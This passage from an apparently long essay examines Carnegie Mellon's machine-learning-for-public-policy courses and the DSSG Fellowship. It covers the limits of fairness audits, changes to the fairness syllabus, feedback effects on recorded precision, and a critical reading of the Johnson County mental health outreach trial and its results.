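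That debate predates the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, which probably makes cut-offs by race riskier for a public agency. Cut-offs by neighbourhood income or school poverty, as in San Jose and DonorsChoose, should raise fewer problems. Where the law is unclear, students could reasonably recommend a larger programme instead, though the agency would have to pay for it.

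### What an audit leaves out

A system with equal error rates can still be unjust. An audit treats the label as the truth, so if police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same behaviour, a model that predicts arrests can pass while repeating the bias. Lamba and colleagues point out that staff may also override the model's list unevenly, and that the help offered may suit some people better than others.

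In Los Angeles, Rodolfa and colleagues had a partial answer to the problem of biased labels. The office would use a person's plan only if that person returned with a new case, so it needed to predict contact with the justice system, whether or not the contact was fair. They also offered the office an alternative to equal recall, in which groups with higher rates of return would get proportionally higher recall to narrow existing disparities over time. Even then, if policing was uneven, Black and Hispanic people would still have been more exposed to arrest.

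Students consider broader questions alongside the audit. They read a study of an algorithm for managing patients' health care that was racially biased because it used costs as a stand-in for medical need. They also read the opening chapter of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which derives fair principles from what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. In 2023, Ghani required Aziz Huq's article on racial equity in criminal justice algorithms, which proposes judging such systems by their long-term effect on racial disparities. A separate ethics class uses a Princeton case study on public sector data to discuss privacy, transparency and accountability.

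DSSG's ethics checklist for Fellowship projects begins before there is a model to audit. Teams first consider whether the problem is a symptom of a larger one, whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and whether the people affected have a voice. Later they consider consent, bias in data collection, and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

Together, these materials rebut the criticism that the courses reduce justice to a ratio. Students get less practice in acting on the conclusion that a model isn't worth building, because a team with such doubts can include them in its recommendations but still has to build a model.

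### Fairness teaching in 2023 and 2025

In 2023, ML in Practice gave fairness much more time, making it one of the course's three modules. The module had an introduction, separate classes on methods applied before, during and after training, and a review. Each team had to try one method of each type on its own project and write three to four pages on the results, for 15 per cent of the grade. This let students check whether a method that worked in a paper also worked on their data.

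In autumn 2025, *Machine Learning in Practice* had one introductory class on fairness, on 30 October, and no longer had the three methods classes. Rawls was still required reading, but Huq had become optional. The syllabus has no explanation for the change, but it does include a note that students would help choose the topics for the second half of the term.

The fairness project had also become optional, so a team could pick uncertainty or drift instead and complete the work described in the public syllabus without auditing its model for bias.

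## Field trials, deployment and the training of practitioners

A model that beats the baseline on old records and passes a bias audit can still make no difference to an agency. Staff may distrust its list of people to help, or the help they offer may not work for those people. In *10718*, Ghani spent two classes on field trials, which he calls "the only way to truly understand how well your model works". A field trial should measure the accuracy of the predictions and the effect on people's lives. Rodolfa and colleagues list designing such experiments and getting comments from the staff who use a model among a data scientist's core skills.

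### When help changes the record

Suppose a model lists 100 people, 60 of whom would return to jail without help. These figures are invented. If outreach keeps 12 of the 60 out of jail, the agency's records will show 48 returns, and the model's precision will seem to have dropped from 60 to 48 per cent. If *p* is the precision without help and *s* is the share of bad outcomes that the help prevents, then:

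*Recorded precision = p × (1 − s)*

An agency with only these records can't tell a worsening model from a successful programme. It needs a comparison group that doesn't get the extra help. Outcomes in that group show how accurate the predictions were, and the difference between the two groups shows how much the help achieved.

Adolfo De Unánue, who co-wrote the residency proposal and now works at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, has made this problem part of a general theory. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), he and Sobrino argue that a model in use becomes part of the system it describes. When prosecutors rank cases by score, the scores affect which witnesses they interview and which evidence they analyse, and so which cases become strong. De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that drift is inevitable and that an audit before launch captures only one moment.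 They want agencies to monitor models continuously and reconsider their goals as conditions change.

If using a model undermines the test it passed, it is unclear how anyone could test it. De Unánue and Sobrino suggest looking for models whose predictions stay accurate after people act on them, and continuing to check that they do. This seems sensible, though they acknowledge they have yet to support the theory with case studies. They also attribute too much of the drift to the models themselves. In Johnson County, Kansas, monthly jail bookings fell by about 40 per cent during the COVID-19 pandemic, for reasons unrelated to any model.

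### What students have to produce

The Lab's final report must include a field trial design of one or two paragraphs. Teams have to explain how they would test whether the model is accurate in practice and whether it helps the organisation reach its goals. Proposing a randomised trial isn't enough, because instructors also grade whether the design is feasible and how it deals with ethical limits, such as those on withholding services from people who need them. The report also includes a one-page summary, policy recommendations and a section on limitations.

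A good trial for DonorsChoose might use the model's list on some days and the simple rule's list on others, with a lottery for reviews to measure how much they help. Four months later, the requests that weren't reviewed would show how accurate each list was. The reviewer would be as busy as before, so the trial wouldn't reduce the total amount of help. But students couldn't run it, because a request can stay open for longer than the autumn term.

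Ghani introduced students to failures of deployment, governance and incentives in the first week of the 2025 course, but the classes on running a model came near the end. The class on drift, on 20 November, had readings on how models lose accuracy over time, how to detect changes in health data, and how to build models that work in new settings. A class on ML Ops, which covers putting models into use and keeping them running, followed on 25 November, a week before the final write-ups were due. A team that had chosen drift as its topic could test for it in the DonorsChoose records, but the public syllabus doesn't require students to run a live model.

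### A trial in Johnson County

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, an optional reading for the 2025 field trial classes, describes what a full trial involves. Johnson County's mental health centre wanted to reach people before their next arrest. The centre usually met them through a referral, after a police or ambulance call, or through screening in jail. Its mobile crisis team had time to contact another 100 people a month, and in 2016 the county asked the Fellowship for a model to help choose them.

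The model used linked records from the jail, police, ambulance service, health department and mental health centre. It predicted whether someone who had left jail in the past three years would be booked into jail again within a year. At any time, about 27,000 people had left jail that recently. The centre limited its outreach to the roughly 8,000 who lived in the county and had a record of mental health or substance use problems.

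The researchers tested the model with temporal validation, using a new split for each month from January 2013 to May 2018. In the last test, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail. This was 12 per cent better than ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year, which would have found roughly 70 to 73. They also checked whether the centre was already reaching the people with the highest scores. Of the top 100 in January 2019, only 10 had contact with it in the following month.

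For the trial, the researchers randomly assigned each eligible person to an outreach group or a control group. Each month they gave the crisis team 100 names from the outreach group:

- 40 from the highest-risk fifth, drawn from the 50 people with the highest scores
- 40 from the middle fifth, chosen at random
- 20 from the lowest two fifths, chosen at random

The researchers drew a matching list from the control group. The crisis team didn't know anyone's level of risk. Staff phoned each person and then visited their home, but during the pandemic they sent a letter instead of visiting. The analysis counted everyone on the outreach list, including people staff never reached, because failed attempts are part of the programme's cost.

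The researchers answered the concern about withholding services by saying that people in the control group could still use every existing service, that the crisis team was already making as many extra contacts as it could, and that it was unclear who would benefit most. These are good reasons for a lottery when there isn't enough help for everyone. They would be less convincing if the team had time to contact the control group too.

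### Results for the highest-risk group

The model predicted well on new cases. In the control group, 51 per cent of people in the highest-risk tier had a new booking within a year, far more than in the other tiers. This is lower than the 82 per cent in the historical test, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The trial included only residents with a record of mental health or substance use problems. People became ineligible for a year after appearing on two monthly lists, so the researchers had to keep moving down the ranking. The pandemic also reduced bookings.

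The table shows the results for the highest-risk tier. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | Approximate 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the centre's services | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 | 0.002 |
| Entered one of its programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | −1.0 to +10.0 | 0.10 |
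| Ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | −9.2 to +3.4 | 0.37 |
| Arrest in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 | 0.10 |
| New jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 | 0.41 |
| Days in the county jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25.1 to +1.5 | 0.08 |

Outreach clearly led more people to use the centre, and that result would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction for testing six outcomes in three tiers. The other estimates are all in the hoped-for direction, but each is also compatible with no effect. The researchers see "a consistent story" in them, but the consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because one arrest can lead to a booking and then to days in jail.

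The trial was too small to settle whether outreach keeps people out of jail. A trial would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 3.7 points on bookings. This one had 276 high-risk people in the outreach group and 232 in the control group.

The preprint's text gives a total of 3,221 participants, but the groups in its table add up to 1,523. The smaller figure must be closer, because enrolment ran from May 2019 to January 2020, and nine months of lists with 100 names in each group would have only 1,800 places. The standard errors also fit the smaller figure. The preprint still contains notes between its authors, so the larger figure may be a drafting mistake.

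### What the trial could not show

The trial measured the effect of outreach on high-risk people, but not whether machine learning was better than the simple rule at finding them. The model's scores had placed everyone in the highest-risk tier, and the researchers had no group chosen by the simple rule for comparison. Since the simple rule would have found at least 70 of the 100, a county without data scientists might get much of the benefit by sorting its jail records.

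It is also unclear how far down the risk ranking outreach would work. Effects on arrests, bookings and jail time were small and inconsistent in the lower tiers, which eases the worry that the programme cannot help the people at highest risk. But the trial left out the second-highest fifth, and the researchers accept that people at intermediate risk need more study.

Everyone's follow-up year overlapped with the pandemic. The estimated falls in arrests and bookings were larger for people who joined before October 2019, but neither was statistically significant. The records also missed care from other providers, arrests outside the two largest cities, and time in state prison. More use of the centre may mean people got care they needed, but the researchers had no direct measure of health.

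The preprint doesn't compare the effects of outreach by race. The model was less accurate for Black people in the middle and lower parts of the ranking, and the researchers planned to add their fairness corrections as they worked towards regular use. They couldn't estimate the value of other work the crisis team might have done in the same hours. Seven of the twelve authors worked for the county, so this wasn't an independent evaluation, though random assignment limits how much their involvement could have affected the results.

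### Working with a partner agency

Three years passed between the first Johnson County model and the start of the trial, and enrolment and follow-up took almost two more. A student on a one-term course can design such a trial but not see its results. Fellowship trainees get closer to deployment because they work for an agency that has a decision to make and staff to carry it out.

DSSG's *What Makes a Strong Data Science for Social Good Project Partner?* (2026) sets out what a partner agency must provide. The agency should control the decision the model will inform and assign staff, usually one or two people, to spend a meaningful part of their time on the project. Before the summer, it has to help scope the work and arrange legal access to the data. During the project, its staff meet the fellows weekly and comment on prototypes. DSSG also wants to know where the model's output will appear,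 who will use it and how the agency will measure its impact.

DSSG calls the partner the strongest predictor of a project's success, a claim based on its experience rather than any published comparison. This is plausible, since a model is of little use to an agency that won't act on it. However, DSSG leaves evaluation, monitoring and planning for implementation until after the summer, when most fellows have gone. Fellows learn to prepare a system for use, but the summer is too short for them to see whether it works. Of the formats that Ghani and his colleagues have described, only the proposed three-year degree would be long enough for a student to follow a project like Johnson County's through its trial.

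### The Fellowship since 2013

The Fellowship began in 2013, and by about 2017 it had trained 170 fellows and completed 52 projects, according to DSSG. It was then receiving around 900 applications a year for 42 places. Each summer cost about $1.2 million, or nearly $29,000 per fellow, though this included staff who worked the rest of the year to find projects and negotiate access to data. DSSG gives examples of what fellows built, such as a system to identify police officers at risk of harmful incidents, but does not say how many projects agencies put into use.

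The programme ran in Chicago and Lisbon in 2018 and added two British sites for 2019. After a break during the pandemic, it reopened at Carnegie Mellon in 2022 with 24 fellows and six projects, according to the DSSG news archive (2026). It didn't run in Pittsburgh in 2025.

The latest cohort trained at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore from 25 May to 31 July 2026. Joint Lab's *William Thompson joins the Data Science for Social Good Fellowship* (2026) names the host as the university's Bloomberg Center for Government Excellence. The programme lasted ten weeks, two fewer than in 2022. It was also less international, because DSSG accepted only graduate students already at American universities and couldn't support visas.

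### Training government employees

Fellows usually leave an agency when their project ends, but the agency's own employees can keep using what they learn. Since 2015, Ghani has taught courses for these employees called Applied Data Analytics for Policy, which he created with the economist Julia Lane and the survey methodologist Frauke Kreuter. He also runs workshops for organisations on scoping projects and dealing with bias. His teaching page describes this work but gives no attendance figures or evaluation results, so it does not show how many agencies the training has changed.

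Ghani, Lane and Kreuter also edited a textbook, *Big Data and Social Science*, with Ian Foster and Ron Jarmin. It is free to read online, so staff can use it without attending a class.

### How far the teaching has spread

Cohen recommends the same textbook in the 2026 version of ML in Practice. That version's description shares several phrases with Ghani's, including a warning that common assumptions "break down" in the real world. Cohen also kept the emphasis on formulating problems, using baselines and considering fairness. Parts of the course therefore outlasted a change of teacher, though new instructors often inherit a course's description.

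DSSG credits the Fellowship with inspiring similar programmes at Georgia Tech, the University of Washington and IBM Research. In Germany, the statistics department at LMU Munich and the Munich Center for Machine Learning set up what DSSG Munich's *About DSSG* calls "our own version" of the Fellowship. De Unánue and Sobrino draw on the Fellowship's work and recommend that machine learning courses teach the action and the baseline before techniques. But De Unánue helped to develop this approach, so his support for it isn't independent.

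According to his home page, Ghani has also testified to a Senate committee about governing AI through government purchasing and to a congressional task force about AI bias in financial services. His recent reports include one on using AI in state and local government decisions, from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. These invitations are a sign of his standing as an expert, but they aren't evidence that his students do better work.

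No published study appears to have compared former fellows, or former students of the Carnegie Mellon courses, with similar people who trained elsewhere. DSSG describes its fellows as "equipped to identify, scope, and solve real-world social issues", but gives no test results or career records to support this. The Fellowship could run a field trial when it has more good applicants than places, by filling the last places by lottery and following both the winners and the losers for several years. Researchers could then see which group was more likely to compare models with a sensible baseline, audit them for bias and test them in the field. With cohorts as small as the 24 fellows of 2022, they would probably have to combine several summers to learn much.
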